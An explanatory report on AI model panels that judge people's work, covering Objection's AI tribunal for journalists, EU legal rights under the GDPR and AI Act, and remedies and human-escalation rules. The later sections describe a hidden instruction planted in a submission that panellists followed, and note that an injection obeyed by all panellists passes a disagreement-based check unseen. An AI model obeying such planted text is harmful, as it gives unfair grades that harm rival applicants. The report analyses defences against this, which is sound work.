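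That is better notice than most people judged by a panel get. But accounts differ on the consequences of refusing to take part. La Notizia reports that the platform returned an "indeterminable" verdict if the journalist did not participate. Oligarch Watch, in *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI*, describes a sample template in which reporters lost points for not participating, though the company had not yet publicly graded any real journalist. Both could be true, since the platform could return a neutral verdict on the article and still lower the reporter's score.

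To defend an accurate story, a reporter might also have to break a promise of confidentiality. The evidence ranking put primary documents at the top and anonymous sources near the bottom. According to Oligarch Watch, D'Souza said that journalists would need to upload information identifying their anonymous sources to Objection's AI systems. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *This startup wants AI to police the media*, said anonymous sources are essential to some national security reporting.

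The site also published active cases and the evidence so far, which let outsiders find faults before a verdict. The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (2026) examined a case about a Mirror article on the death of an Amazon worker, which repeated a report by The Western Edge and credited it. The evidence list included other outlets that had repeated the report, but not the original story. D'Souza replied that repetition is no defence to defamation. His reply explains why the company pursued the Mirror's reporter, but not why the original story was missing from the evidence.

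The case page named no investigator. D'Souza told The Intercept that anonymity protected investigators from bribery and that the company would publish the name when the investigation ended. This is a fair reason for temporary secrecy, but a journalist who suspected the investigator of bias could not object until it was too late to affect the verdict. The system that combined the models' judgements was proprietary. Neither The Intercept nor Salon mentions an appeal against a finished verdict.

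La Notizia describes another tool, Fire Blanket, which labelled stories on X as "under investigation" before any assessment. Even if the journalist won, the story would have carried the label in the meantime. The same article quotes Chris Mattei, a First Amendment lawyer, who compared the service to a protection racket for the rich and powerful, and Jane Kirtley, a media law professor, who asked why anyone should assume a model is more reliable than the journalist who did the research.

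D'Souza answered that suing is too slow and expensive for almost everyone, and that an AI tribunal reduces human bias. He cited a paper by two University of Chicago scholars in which a GPT model followed precedent 99% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. The Intercept points out that the scholars rejected the conclusion that this made the model a better judge, because the model decided cases the way law students do.

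The verdicts had no legal force, and both sides would have had to agree to arbitration. Objection took its site down in late May 2026, soon after D'Souza's interview with The Intercept. He said customers had asked for more complex investigations and that the company was retooling the website.

### Legal rights in the EU

A person graded by a panel in the European Union has firmer rights than a GenLayer appellant or a target of Objection. Those rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, and the AI Act, which adds a separate right to an explanation.

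| Right | When it applies | What the operator has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A fully automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The operator relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make such a decision | Human intervention, and a chance to give a view and contest the decision |
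| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone uses the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects a person, who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except where a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A law that authorises them must include safeguards. An exam board may still be bound by these rules even if an employee signs every result. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A panel's grade could likewise count as a decision if the exam board draws strongly on it.

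The same court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her financially unreliable. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every computing step would not, because she could not have understood it.

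For a panel, this probably means disclosing the kinds of information the panellists used, how their votes became a grade and what would have changed the outcome. An operator might tell a student that three of five panellists failed her essay for lack of evidence, and that with two more sources it would usually have passed. The operator should base that statement on re-running the panel on changed versions of the essay, because the reasons panellists write can leave out what affected their votes. Releasing the full model weights or every prompt would not meet the Court's test of clarity.

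The assessment company in the Austrian case claimed trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs case by case the company's interests against those of the person seeking access. National law can't automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved. An operator that wants to withhold its marking prompts as trade secrets would therefore have to show them to a regulator or judge, and a contract with a model's developer probably wouldn't change that.

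A student may also be able to see what the panellists wrote about her. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, though the exam questions are not. A person wrote the comments in that case, but comments from a model should probably be treated the same way.

Article 86 goes further than the GDPR in that it also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers only what other EU law does not already provide, so the GDPR applies first for fully automated grades. The duty falls on the deployer, which would be the university or employer that uses the panel.

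It is uncertain when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's original timetable set the date at 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk requirements, including the logging duties, but those are in a different chapter, so read literally, Article 86 already applies. An operator could argue that no grading panel counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect on 2 December 2027.

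These rights don't help the rival applicant much. She can ask about her own grade, but the hidden line is in someone else's submission. A regulator or an auditor would have to examine that record for her.

### Choosing a remedy

If the reviewer accepts her challenge, the operator could exclude a panellist that followed the line. Without E's vote, the second round would be 2–2, and the submission would fail because it needs three passes. Excluding E therefore has the same effect as counting its vote as a fail, although E might have voted pass with the line removed, as it did in 4 of the 20 invented re-runs. C's message would also still have influenced B. Exclusion is more suitable for a panellist with a fault that affects many verdicts, since the operator can replace it and regrade the affected work.

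Running the panel again without the line comes closer to what should have happened. The reviewer should start again from the first vote, as in the earlier test of the line. One run is not enough, because the panel in the example passes the clean submission 20% of the time, and the author would have that same chance of keeping the place. If the operator commits to five runs, which take 75 calls in total, and uses the majority result, the chance falls to about 6%.

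A new panel is needed if the old models are no longer available, or if the complaint is about the panellists themselves. It should also read the cleaned submission. But the new panel may mark more strictly or leniently than the old one, so the author's new grade may not be comparable with the rival's old one. To address this, the new panel could grade both submissions, along with a few others near the cut-off.

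A person is the best choice to settle a dispute about meaning, such as whether a sentence is a signpost or a command, though people are slower and also disagree with one another. The person should grade the cleaned submission before seeing the panel's votes, which might otherwise influence the grade. Whether the author cheated is a separate question, because the work may deserve a pass even if the author deserves a penalty.

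In this case, it would be reasonable to start with five clean re-runs and have a person decide if they split 3–2. If the course started three months ago, it may be too late for the rival to join, and the operator may have to offer them a place next year instead. It can do that without removing the author.

### Sending disputed cases to a person automatically

An operator can send a case to a human reviewer whenever the panellists disagree, without waiting for a complaint. This also protects people who never learn that they have a reason to appeal.

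Dussert's monitoring system uses such a rule. Each judge j scores an output u on several legal requirements, and the system combines the scores as

S(j, u) = Σ wᵢ sᵢ(j, u)

where sᵢ is the score for requirement i and wᵢ is its weight. A person decides if the spread of the judges' scores, σ, reaches a threshold ε. Dussert treats disagreement as a sign that the rule itself may be unclear, and suggests that many disagreements about one kind of question could point to a grey area in the law. An earlier method by Jung and colleagues, which Dussert cites, sends a case from a cheaper judge to a stronger one when the first judge is unsure, but a judge that is confidently wrong would not trigger it.

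For pass-or-fail votes scored as 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a 3–2 split, 0.40 for 4–1 and 0 for a unanimous vote. With a threshold of 0.45, only the 3–2 splits would go to a person. The invented case would go to a person in both rounds.

How useful this is depends on how independent the panellists are. Suppose each is right 70% of the time. With the beta-binomial model used earlier for correlated errors, a rule that escalates every 3–2 split gives these results:

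| Error correlation | Cases sent to a person | Share of the panel's wrong verdicts among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 18% |

If the models' errors are independent, the person sees most of the mistakes, but reviewing the cases referred from 50,000 submissions a year, at five minutes each, would take more than 1,800 hours. If the errors are strongly correlated, the workload falls to about 460 hours, but most of the wrong verdicts are 4–1 or 5–0 and never reach a person.

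An injected instruction defeats the rule if all five panellists follow it, because they then agree, σ is zero and the system accepts the verdict. The rule works better against weaker attacks that only some panellists follow, because their disagreement may send the case to a person, as it would have done here. An operator should also send a person any case in which a panellist or detector flags a passage, and a random sample of unanimous verdicts. Checking 1% of 40,000 unanimous verdicts would take about 33 hours a year and would let the operator estimate how often its panel is unanimous and wrong.
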